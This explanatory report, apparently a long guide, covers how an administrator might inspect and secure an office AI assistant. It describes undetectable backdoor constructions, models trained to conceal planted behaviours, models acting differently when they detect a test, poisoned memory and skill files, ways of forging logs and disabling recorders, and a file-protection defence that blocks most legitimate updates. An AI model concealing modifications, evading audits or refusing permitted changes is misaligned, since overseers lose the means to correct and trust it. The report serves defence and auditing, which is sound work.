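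Lindsey also says such tools are needed because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a person who reads only the written reasoning may miss more. Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more practical aims, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

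*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool for translating a model's activations into text. The method trains two copies of the model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description. Agents with this tool did better than other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes succeeded without the model's training data.

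The tool also revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6's activations represented a conversation as a test although the model's text didn't mention one. This is a problem for inspectors who rely on test prompts, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. However, the tool is trained to rebuild activations accurately, and its training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods, and an inspector should do the same.

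The part of a model that detects a backdoor's trigger may not control the behaviour that follows, which can mislead someone trying to remove the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, trained models to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into separate features. The features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some features that detected the trigger had no control over the switch. The researchers also knew the trigger in advance, which an inspector normally doesn't.

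### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The scanners work because a model poisoned in the ordinary way memorises the poisoned examples and responds to partly correct triggers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a more careful attacker could plant some backdoors that leave nothing for a scanner to find.

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few of its digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and it could sell this service to applicants. The bank wants to know whether the classifier has such a backdoor.

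If the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions, it can't find out whether the company has altered the classifier. The company adds a component that treats certain small details of the input as a digital signature and checks it. If the signature is valid, the component changes the decision. Otherwise, the original classifier decides. To find an application on which the altered and original classifiers differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. Even an applicant who had seen several doctored applications could not make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof applies to any classifier, and assumes only that the signature scheme is secure and that the bank has realistic computing power. Their backdoor also survives ordinary further training.

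This result applies only to an inspector who sees the model's answers but not its weights. Someone who can read the whole model might notice the component that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result, which covers an inspector who has every weight and all the training data, but only for much simpler models.

The main attack uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through fixed random functions and trains only a final layer. Each function computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers and b is a random shift. The attacker trains honestly on the agreed data and cheats only when choosing the numbers g. They look random, but adding a secret key k to any input changes g·x by almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Suppose g·x + b is 0.1, so that the function gives 0.81. If the key adds 3.5, the total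 is 3.6 and the function gives −0.81. The key reverses the sign of every function in this way, so the classifier's decision reverses too.

To tell the rigged numbers from random ones, the inspector would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution to it would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar result holds for random networks with a single hidden layer if another statistical problem, sparse PCA, is hard.

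*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the stronger guarantee to neural networks trained in any way, provided the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. A company might do this to protect trade secrets.

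| Result | Models covered | What the inspector has | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Answers only | Secure digital signatures |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random Fourier features | All weights and training data | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, small networks | Random networks with one hidden layer | All weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
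| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any neural network, obfuscated after training | All weights and the network's design | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a demanding form of obfuscation for which cryptographers have candidate designs. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a steganographic function, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text, because an attacker can't make tiny numerical changes to a sentence. They call their constructions purely theoretical.

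In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) turned the random-features backdoor into a working Python program, using two standard numerical libraries, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8 per cent of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4 per cent for a clean one. The secret key reversed 87 per cent of decisions in the first version and more than 99 per cent with stricter parameters. A random false key reversed about half, no better than chance. Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the answers, found no significant difference between the backdoored classifier and a clean one.

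The program shows that an attacker doesn't need special cryptographic software, but it is much weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. Collins and colleagues ran the same tests on two clean models and again found no difference, which doesn't show that the tests could have caught a real one. They also used inputs of at most 128 numbers, while the underlying problem becomes hard only as inputs get longer, and they did not test how hard it is. They point out that anyone who uses the backdoor adds the same key each time, so the repeated change might show up in a log of inputs.

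None of these theorems guarantees that someone could hide a backdoor from an inspector who has the weights of a language model trained and published in the usual way. Such a model isn't built from random Fourier features, and its developer doesn't obfuscate it. No theorem guarantees that the inspector could find a backdoor in such a model, either.

The signature result matters more for the office assistant, because the firm sees only the supplier's answers. Without changing the model, the supplier could add a few lines of ordinary code to its server that check each request for a valid signature and send the signed ones to a different program. The administrator couldn't detect this by testing from outside, however many prompts they tried. The firm could rule it out by running the public weights on its own machine, or by getting attestation that covers the supplier's server code as well as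 the model.

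## What the assistant's own answers are worth

The office administrator could have started by asking the assistant whether anyone had modified it. That takes a minute, but how reliable the answer is depends on where its text comes from.

### Where the answer comes from

A language model writes a reply by predicting one token after another from the text it has received. The weights determine each prediction, but they aren't part of that text, and no step of the calculation hashes them. A model therefore has no direct way to obtain the hash of its own weights.

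Training can't supply the hash either, because a developer can compute it only after training has finished. Training the model further to recite the hash would change the weights and make the hash wrong. Someone would have to find weights that make the model output their own hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

This leaves four sources for an answer to "Are you modified?"

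| Source | What it can contribute | Why the answer may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | General facts about AI models, and often the model's name | It ends before anyone installs the assistant |
| System prompt | Whatever name, version or assurance somebody typed there | Anyone who can edit the prompt can change it |
| Memory and other files | Notes from earlier sessions | An intruder may have written them |
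| The output of a command | A real hash of a file on the disk | The operating system may falsify it, or the model may copy it wrongly |

The last source looks the most promising, because the assistant can hash the weight files and report the result if the model runs on the office computer. But that check still runs inside the system under inspection, and the office's model runs at its supplier, so there are no local weight files to hash.

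An assistant can also give a false answer without being told to deceive. Suppose the contractor changed the supplier's address in the settings file. Unless the assistant opens that file, the text that reaches the model contains no sign of the change, so the model will probably answer that everything is normal.

### Models that give the wrong name

Researchers have tested the easier question of whether a model can give its own name. The right answer is public, so they can check the replies.

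Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked 27 models up to 77 questions each, and seven of the models misidentified themselves in some way. The researchers explain that a model has no built-in knowledge of what it is, so developers have to train it to give the right name. Because the confused models had clearly different word patterns, the researchers concluded that they had made up the wrong names and were not copies of one another.

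That comparison can show that one model isn't a renamed copy of another, but it is weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on the other's answers. *some models don't identify with their official name*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, lists such training among several likely causes of a model giving the wrong name. It also suggests that early models called themselves ChatGPT because their training text contained hardly any other example of an AI assistant.

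Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, had apparently acknowledged to users that OpenAI developed it. By the time Li and colleagues tested it for their 2024 study, it answered every question about its identity with the same prepared paragraph, which gave the right name. The correct answer shows that iFlytek had fixed the reply. Spark would probably recite the same paragraph if someone altered the model in other ways.

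A larger survey in 2026, *who do llms self identify as*, asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, with no system prompt. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1 per cent of its answers. Across all models, about 8 per cent of answers gave a wrong name. Models made the fewest mistakes in English and the most in Japanese.

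These errors can follow a regular pattern. Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI, sometimes gives the wrong name for itself, and that name is almost always Claude. An inspector who got this answer from a service that advertises Kimi might conclude that the supplier had swapped the model, although the genuine Kimi also gives it. Asking "Are you Claude?" is even less reliable, because some models agree with a name the question suggests. They accept Qwen most often and almost never accept Mistral or Llama.

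Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tried harder to produce wrong names. They assume that models answer direct questions adequately, so their questions are indirect. In one, they ask the model to imagine a museum exhibit about itself fifty years from now and complete a sentence on the wall naming its developer. In another, a user needs the model's name for an expenses claim. If the model avoids the question, a second AI model asks up to three more, each more direct than the last.

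Krishna and Jain ran 120 such conversations with each of 16 models, or 90 if the model couldn't read images. MiniMax-M2.5 stated a false identity outright in 82 per cent of them, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B had rates near zero. The rate also differed sharply between versions of the same product, falling from 74 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14 per cent for Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 11 per cent for Kimi K2.6. A third AI model judged all the conversations. When Krishna and Jain checked some of its verdicts by hand, they found that it hadn't consistently separated outright claims from hedged ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

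An assistant giving the wrong name for itself is poor evidence of tampering unless the inspector knows how often the approved model does so in the same language and with the same system prompt. The administrator can find out by running the public weights on a trusted machine and asking the same questions.

### One line in the prompt

The assistant's name and developer would not tell an administrator whether it is a quantised copy, because the copy shares both its family and its developer with the original. Only technical details would distinguish them. Cai and colleagues asked four open-weight models and their 8-bit copies about their identity, 500 times each. The answers gave only general information, such as "Gemma" and "Google DeepMind". Direct questions about the number of parameters or the precision of the weights succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and the models often refused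 or invented a figure.

Three of the models, none of them from Meta, then received a system prompt stating that the model was LLaMA, developed by Meta AI. This usually changed the identity the model gave. Occasionally a model contradicted the prompt, and one reply named Mistral AI as the developer and denied any link with Meta.

Developers use the same technique for legitimate purposes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends that developers who want Claude to identify itself correctly put the model's name in the prompt. Anthropic's own prompt for its chat apps, published as *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), opens with the model's name and version. It adds that users can switch models during a conversation, so an earlier message that gives a different name may be accurate. An assistant that gives its exact version is often repeating text from its prompt.

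A system prompt changes the name a model gives itself much more easily than it changes the model's answers to other questions. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that records how 94 models answer a set of questions in one word each, then matches an unidentified model to the closest record. In one test, which asked 31 questions four times each, the method identified all 14 models when they had no system prompt. When the system prompt called the model "Ava, a friendly assistant", the method still identified 91 per cent, although its records came from models without a system prompt.

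The method was also tested on ten models at a second host, and the scorer recorded its guesses before the answers were revealed. The method identified all ten with the full set of questions and eight with the best twenty. Ten models are too few for a precise success rate, and the study gives a range of 69 to 100 per cent for the perfect score. Because the method finds the nearest known model, it suits an inspector who suspects that a completely different model is running. A slightly altered copy could still be closest to the original and pass.

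### What a denial is worth

Suppose the administrator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone has modified the assistant. Suppose also that unmodified assistants answer "I am unmodified" 99 per cent of the time, and modified ones 97 per cent. These rates are invented, but they reflect the fact that most changes leave the model with no reason to answer differently. Among 10,000 assistants in the administrator's position, the answers would be:

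| | Modified | Unmodified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies any modification | 485 | 9,405 | 9,890 |
| Reports a modification | 15 | 95 | 110 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,890 assistants that deny being modified, 485 (4.9 per cent) are modified. A denial therefore lowers the administrator's estimate of the risk from 5 to 4.9 per cent.

Repeating the question helps very little. Even if the answers were independent, the administrator would need 81 denials in a row to bring the suspicion down to 1 per cent. The answers are not independent, because the same prompt and weights produce all of them.

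An admission of modification is stronger evidence than a denial. Modified assistants deny a change almost as often as unmodified ones (97 against 99 per cent), but they report one three times as often (3 against 1 per cent). Of the 110 assistants that report a modification, 15 are modified, so an admission raises the probability of modification from 5 to about 14 per cent. An admission also tends to contain something the administrator can check, such as a file name or the wording of an instruction.

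Grok's conflicting replies in May 2025 fit this pattern, since the ones that mentioned an instruction were closer to the truth than the denial.

Most admissions would still be false alarms, because models invent things. In the table, 95 of the 110 admissions come from unmodified assistants. Attempts to make a model more honest can produce more false admissions. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their models' activations towards honesty, the models often reported bad behaviour they did not have, and the automated auditor followed false leads.

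The invented 97 per cent may also be too low for an assistant that a skilled attacker has altered. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with planted behaviours whose developers had trained them not to reveal those behaviours. Neither model ever described its planted behaviour, either when asked directly or when pressed harder to admit it. If every modified assistant were like these two, a denial would raise the administrator's estimate of the probability of modification from 5 to 5.05 per cent, because only unmodified assistants would ever report a change, and they would do so by mistake.

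### Training a model to describe its own changes

The stronger case for self-reports is that training a model on a behaviour sometimes also enables it to describe that behaviour, even though it can't read its own weights. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in their models and found that many of the models readily described them when asked. The researchers wanted targets that were hard to audit, so they counted these admissions as a flaw and trained the models further until they stopped.

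Shenoy and colleagues developed a tool that draws out such descriptions on purpose. It applies to models that someone has fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller set of examples, and it works as follows:

1. Take a base model and make several hundred copies. Fine-tune each copy to show a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools whatever the topic, or adding errors when a user asks for help with spelling.
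2. Train one small set of extra weights, the introspection adapter, on all the copies together. With the adapter attached, each copy should answer general questions about itself by describing its own behaviour.
3. Train the adapter again to prefer accurate descriptions over plausible but wrong ones.
4. Attach the adapter to a fine-tuned model that nobody has examined, and ask it the same questions.

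They tried the adapter on the 56 models with hidden behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues had built. It correctly described the hidden behaviour at least once for 50 of them, even though all 56 had been trained not to admit it. An AI auditor using the adapter succeeded in 59 per cent of its runs, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. The lead may be smaller, since the best text-only tool reached 58 per cent in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests.

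The adapter also gave useful results on models unlike those used to train it. One, a replica of Marks and colleagues' model with the concealed objective, had learned 52 related habits. Over 100 questions, it described 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but it never stated the objective. Nine other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. With the adapter, seven of them reported in at least one run that they no longer refused such requests, but none mentioned the code.

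The adapter's main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to report behaviours from its training even on models that don't have them, especially the base model. This matters for an inspector because an unmodified model is the usual case. On the two models from Taylor and colleagues' game, which deliberately did badly on tests, the adapter reported this behaviour in 33 per cent of answers, compared with about 16 per cent on models that didn't do it.

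### Eight models and one adapter

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested how reliable an introspection adapter is from one model to the next. They used eight fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each copy 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one of the five answers described the right behaviour.

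| Result of the fine-tuning | Questions with a correct report |
|---|---|
| Adds French phrases when the prompt contains some French | 1.00 |
| Formats the answer as a command-line session when the prompt includes a personal aside | 1.00 |
| Gives harmful advice in some contexts | 0.37 |
| No planted behaviour, only more thorough answers | 0.36 |
| Brings up German nationalism and imperial or Nazi history | 0.33 |
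| Gives false answers to direct questions | 0.08 |
| Phrases answers to word-counting tasks as requests for cooperation | near 0 |
| Switches entirely to French after a secret marker | 0.00 |

The adapter always found one of the two French behaviours and never found the other, though they are very similar. For the last two models in the table, where it failed completely, at least 99 per cent of its answers confidently described some other behaviour. Its success rate on the model trained to add French phrases fell from 1.00 to 0.10 when Kutsyk and Zieliński taught that behaviour with different fine-tuning settings.

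A proposed alternative, called SAR, trains a separate adapter for each model under inspection. It needs the data used to fine-tune the model. It first runs the model on that data and on ordinary prompts, and records the activations just before each answer. The average difference between the two sets of activations represents what the model learned. SAR then trains the adapter to keep the activations shifted in that direction while the model answers questions about itself. A further condition keeps the answers to plain English descriptions, because otherwise a model that had learned to write in French might just start writing in French.

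SAR averaged 0.66 across the eight models and never fell below 0.10, while the introspection adapter averaged 0.39. SAR invented behaviours in 29 per cent of its answers, compared with 59 per cent for the adapter. Those figures depend on an AI judge. Six independent raters estimated that SAR reduced inventions by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, so the improvement is real, but the researchers' description of it as "roughly halves" is generous.

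Some evidence suggests that SAR's reports reflect what the model learned and don't just repeat the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied SAR to five snapshots of the model taken during the training on the secret marker. At most 8 per cent of the questions produced a correct report before the model had learned to switch languages reliably, and more than half did afterwards.

SAR describes the behaviour but doesn't find what triggers it, and it often invents a trigger. It also needs the contractor's training data, which an inspector who suspects the contractor is unlikely to have. Both methods require the model's weights and the ability to attach new ones, so neither works on a model that can be reached only over a network. The office administrator could use an introspection adapter on the public weights if one existed for that model, but the result would describe those weights, not the supplier's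 copy.

### When the question looks like a test

All of these questions are also predictable. Cai and colleagues point out that a dishonest supplier can recognise "What model are you?" and send it to the genuine model. On an altered office computer, a few lines in the agent program could catch any message containing the word "modified" and return a prepared denial without calling a model.

A model can also respond differently to a test without any such program. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour that hid messages about AI welfare in the model's output, but only when the text suggested that the output would become training data for other models. They also planted praise for Anthropic's researchers, which an auditor from Anthropic would have set off by giving an honest introduction. Neither behaviour needed a secret word to trigger it. A model's text may not reveal that it has made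 such a distinction, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6.

These cases don't show how often a modified assistant would change its answers during an inspection, and the rate probably varies a lot depending on who modified it. The administrator can reduce the problem by making the tests resemble ordinary work, for example by giving the assistant a normal invoice and recording what it does instead of asking how it handles invoices. The administrator can also give the same invoice to a copy built from the approved files on a clean machine and compare the two sets of actions. A difference is a reason to look further, though some differences will be due to chance.

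Questions emailed to the shared mailbox would look less like an inspection. But a stranger's request for the assistant's instructions looks like an attack, and a properly configured assistant should refuse it.

### Carrying evidence that others can check

The assistant can still help the inspector with tasks that don't require believing it. In remote attestation, for example, it can carry the inspector's random number to the security chip and bring back the signed statement, which the administrator then checks on a separate computer.

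An altered assistant can refuse a request for the signed statement or return nothing, but it can't forge the statement or reuse an old one. The statement must also be tied to the current session, as in Cohere's and Apple's services, or it could come from another machine. The assistant only relays the statement, so if it adds "and I am unmodified", the signature doesn't cover those words.

The statement can run to thousands of characters, and a model that retypes it may get one wrong, which would make the check fail on an unmodified machine. The assistant should therefore save the statement as a file and send the file. If the check still fails, the administrator should repeat it with a new number before drawing any conclusion. If the assistant's statements keep failing, it has given no evidence in its own favour, whatever explanation it offers.

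The assistant can also suggest where to look. The administrator can ask which files it loads before it reads the mailbox, which tasks run on a schedule, and which outside addresses it contacted this week. Suppose it lists six instruction files and the administrator's inventory has five. The assistant may have invented the sixth, but the administrator can quickly check the copy of the disk. If the file exists, the inventory was incomplete. A list that matches the inventory is much less informative, because an altered assistant could leave out the sixth file.

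## Keeping the result valid while the assistant changes and acts

Suppose the office administrator inspects the assistant on a Friday and finds nothing wrong. On Monday the assistant reads the weekend's email, adds three lines about suppliers to its memory file and installs an update to a skill. Friday's result now describes a slightly different assistant from the one that is running. To keep the result useful, the administrator needs to account for every change to the files the assistant loads and keep a record of its actions that nobody can edit unnoticed.

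### Capability, identity and knowledge

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides OpenClaw's persistent state into capability (what the assistant can do), identity (who it is and how it should behave) and knowledge (what it has learned).

| Kind | Files in OpenClaw | When they normally change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The skills folder, with descriptions and scripts | When somebody installs or updates a skill |
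| Identity | Four text files with the persona, values, operating rules and a profile of the owner | At set-up, and seldom afterwards |
| Knowledge | A memory file of facts, preferences and habits | Most working days |

Identity and knowledge files take effect only through the model, which might refuse a suspicious sentence in them. But most models run the scripts in a skill without reading them first, so they have no chance to refuse suspicious code.

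Old text can survive in session transcripts as well as in the memory file. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that the program stores these transcripts, and that errors or planted content in them can affect later sessions and, on a shared installation, other users. The administrator should list the transcripts along with the memory file.

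### What one altered file can do

Wang and colleagues measured how much an assistant's behaviour changes when somebody alters one kind of file. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with working connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and the machine's files. They wrote 12 scenarios in which the assistant could do harm, for example by leaking private data, losing money or deleting files. They counted how often it took the harmful action without asking first, and averaged each figure over five runs.

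| Files | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Identity altered | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability altered | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |
| Knowledge altered | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |

The researchers designed the cases by hand for a single platform, so the table can't show how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use. But the model and the agent program are the same within each column, so an inspector who checked only those two would have passed the assistant in every row.

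The models usually complied when the researchers asked them to write a false entry in the memory file. Opus 4.6 did so 75 per cent of the time, and the other three models at least 98 per cent of the time.

False entries make an unusual request look normal. A note in memory might describe a routine that never existed, and a line in the owner's profile might name a contact whom the owner never approved. The administrator can check a supposed routine against the firm's books, but a supposed preference is not recorded anywhere else, so somebody has to ask the person concerned.

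### The price of freezing the files

An obvious defence is to stop the files from changing. Wang and colleagues tried a version they call file protection. They instructed the assistant to be cautious about editing its identity and knowledge files and to wait for the owner's approval, then sent it matched sets of harmful and legitimate updates.

| Model | Harmful updates written, before and after | Legitimate updates written, before and after |
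|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |
| Average | 87.0% → 5.0% | 100% → 6.2% |

The protection blocked most harmful updates, but it also blocked nearly as large a share of the legitimate ones. With Sonnet 4.5, harmful updates were slightly more likely to get through than legitimate ones, so the model did not distinguish between them.

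The result is a little less bleak than it seems, because the assistant was supposed to wait for approval, so an owner could still have approved the blocked updates. Reviewing them would take the owner's time, and the test didn't measure how well a busy owner separates good updates from bad ones. The protection is also only an instruction to the model. A script in a skill could write to the same files without going through the model, and Wang and colleagues did not apply the protection to skills.

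The best of their other defences was a security skill with a checklist that the assistant goes through before acting. On Sonnet 4.5, it cut the rate of harmful actions to 17.5 per cent when the assistant's knowledge had been altered and 9.2 per cent when its identity had been altered. When its skills had been altered, the rate fell only to 63.8 per cent, because the scripts run outside the model's reasoning.

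The office assistant's memory file changes on about 250 days a year, so a plain nightly hash comparison would raise about 250 alarms. An alarm caused by a planted line would look exactly like the others, and the administrator would soon stop reading the alarms.

### A procedure for files that change

The administrator can treat files differently according to whether they ought to change.

1. **Compare fixed files by hash.** These are the agent program, the prompt, skills, plugins, settings, scheduled tasks and the identity files. The assistant's account should have no permission to write to them. Any change needs a named person's approval, and that person saves the new hash and the date on another machine.
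2. **Keep every version of growing files.** These are the memory file and the transcripts. Another machine fetches a copy each night, so the assistant needs no access to the place where the copies are.
3. **Record the source of each addition.** The record gives the date, the email, message or person that the information came from, and whoever approved it.
4. **Read only what is new.** The administrator compares today's version with the last approved one and reads the difference.

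Suppose the memory file had 420 lines when the administrator last approved it and has 447 today. The administrator hashes the first 420 lines and compares the result with the saved hash. If they match, the old lines are unchanged, and only the 27 new ones need reading. Suppose 25 of those match emails on the mail server. Of the other two, one is a note that a colleague prefers short replies, and the other is a note that invoices from a certain supplier no longer need a second signature. Nobody in the office remembers deciding that, so the administrator removes the line and then looks for the session that produced it.

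Some assistants periodically condense their notes, which changes the old lines too. The hash of the first 420 lines will then no longer match, even if nobody has tampered with the file, and the administrator has to compare the versions line by line.

Few offices will approve every line, so a sensible compromise is to require approval only for lines that grant a permission, name an account or address, or describe a standing routine. A separate program should hold those lines back until a person releases them, because a rule in the prompt depends on the model to apply it. If the assistant itself records a line's source, such as "from the owner", the administrator should confirm it against a copy of the message that the assistant can't edit.

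### What a record of actions has to contain

Even careful control of the files doesn't show what the assistant did with them. Nian and colleagues give the example of a company assistant that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it shouldn't have. They list five conditions that a record must meet before anyone can reach a sound verdict on such a case.

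| Condition | The auditor's question | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows that the assistant queried a database, but not what it asked for or received |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that a rule blocked a first attempt and that the assistant reworded the email and tried again |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log has no field for approvals |
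| Responsibility attribution | Who or what caused it? | The log names the tool, but not the skill that called it or the user who set the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Anyone with access to the log can edit it |

Operators can easily overlook whether a log records what an auditor needs to check a policy. Suppose the assistant may not email an outsider without a manager's approval. If the log has no approval field, an auditor cannot tell from it whether the assistant complied, however many entries it has. The operator therefore has to decide which rules matter before choosing what to log.

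Gaps in lifecycle coverage are hard to measure because a missing log entry for an approval can mean either that nobody gave the approval or that nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that the software may have to explicitly mark the start and end of every stage, and they consider measuring these gaps an open problem.

Checking an assistant's tool requests need not slow it down much. A firewall called Aegis intercepts each request before it reaches the tool, checks it against the operator's rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 requests it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless requests (1.2 per cent). It recorded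 which component made each request, but not always the whole chain of delegation behind it.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a record from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change an entry without detection |
| 1 | Append-only | The system refuses to delete or reorder entries |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before, so an edit breaks the later links |
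| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system |

Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The log that Microsoft describes as a principle for Windows would presumably belong at level 2 or 3.

A hash chain follows the same rule as the registers of a TPM, except that the log stores every value beside its record:

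hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁ followed by record n)

Suppose the office assistant's log has 10,000 records and an intruder changes record 500. The stored h₅₀₀ no longer matches the record, so anyone who recomputes the chain will notice, unless the intruder also replaces h₅₀₀ and every later hash up to h₁₀₀₀₀. That is 10,000 − 500 + 1 = 9,501 hashes. An ordinary computer can calculate about a million short SHA-256 hashes a second, so replacing them takes about a hundredth of a second, after which the whole chain passes the check.

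The repair does change the last hash, so the administrator can detect the forged chain by comparing its last hash with a copy of h₁₀₀₀₀ that the intruder can't reach. The copy can be on another machine or on paper, but not in the shared mailbox. Someone could also delete the last 200 records. The remaining 9,800 would still form a valid chain, and only the saved hash or a saved count would show that anything is missing.

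The copy protects only the records that existed when the administrator made it. With an hourly copy, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of the log. Sending every record to another machine as soon as the assistant acts prevents most of this. Signing the log adds little if the key is on the assistant's machine, because an intruder with administrator rights can use the key to sign a forged log.

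None of this helps if an altered agent program wrote a false record, because the chain preserves false and true records alike.

### Recording from the kernel

The operating system's kernel carries out every file access, program start and network connection, so a recorder in the kernel can log them without relying on the agent program to report them. On Linux, an administrator can do this with eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel after checking that they are safe to run.

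*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make two recordings at once. One contains the text that passes between the agent program and the model, captured at the encryption library before outgoing text is encrypted and after incoming text is decrypted. The other contains what the machine did. AgentSight links them using three clues: whether the agent program started the process, whether the action came within about 100 to 500 milliseconds of the model's reply, and whether a file name or command in the reply also appears in the action. A second language model then checks the combined trace for anything suspicious.

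Those clues fail when the effect comes later. If an assistant creates a scheduled task, the operating system's scheduler runs it, perhaps hours after the assistant has stopped. To handle this, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each exchange with the model a label and attaches it to whatever the exchange touches. A process passes the label to the processes it starts and the files it writes, and a program that later opens one of those files picks up the label. In one test, the assistant stored an instruction in a file during one session, and the instruction changed its actions in another. AgentLoupe traced those actions back to the exchange that had written the instruction.

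The office administrator could use such labels to trace the unexplained line about invoices from the memory file to the exchange, and from there to the email that the assistant was reading.

Both teams measured how much the recording slows an assistant down on three programming tasks.

| Task | AgentSight, first test | AgentSight, later test | AgentLoupe, later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
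| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times, and Bao and colleagues only five, so some of the variation between tasks is probably due to chance. Neither cost would be a problem for an office.

The accuracy of the links is much less certain. Both teams tested their links on a few cases and report no error rates. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may spread until nearly everything on the machine seems connected to everything else, or may miss a real connection.

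A kernel recorder also has to be protected from the assistant, because an altered assistant with administrator rights could switch it off. If an agent program has its own encryption code, the recorder may need to attach at a different point to read its traffic. The record is sensitive because it includes the readable text of everything the assistant sends to its model, such as the contents of the office's email.

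### What the kernel cannot tell about purpose

A list of system events shows what happened but not why. Zheng and colleagues observe that a monitor limited to these events can't distinguish an assistant writing a data-analysis script from a compromised one writing a malicious program, because in both cases a process creates a file and runs it.

Adding the model's text helps, because the auditor can compare the request with the result. The comparison is still a judgement, and in both systems a language model makes it. The auditing model's conclusion has no measured error rate, and the trace it reads may include text from an attacker. An auditor should treat its report as a reason to look at particular events.

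The purpose of an action isn't always recorded on the machine. Suppose the assistant pays an invoice into a new bank account because a supplier's email asked it to. The record can show the email, the model's reply and the connection to the bank, but not whether the supplier really has a new account. Checking that requires a telephone call to the supplier.

### Checking actions against the assigned job

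Instead of guessing at purposes, an operator can write down which actions the job requires and check for anything else. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system for this on research computing clusters, where many users' jobs share the same machines. They call it AEGIS, but it is unrelated to the Aegis firewall. It works as follows:

1. For each job, the operator writes a profile of the folders, network addresses, tools and amounts of data that the assistant may use. A language model can draft the profile from the job's description.
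2. The system signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so that nobody can substitute a looser one.
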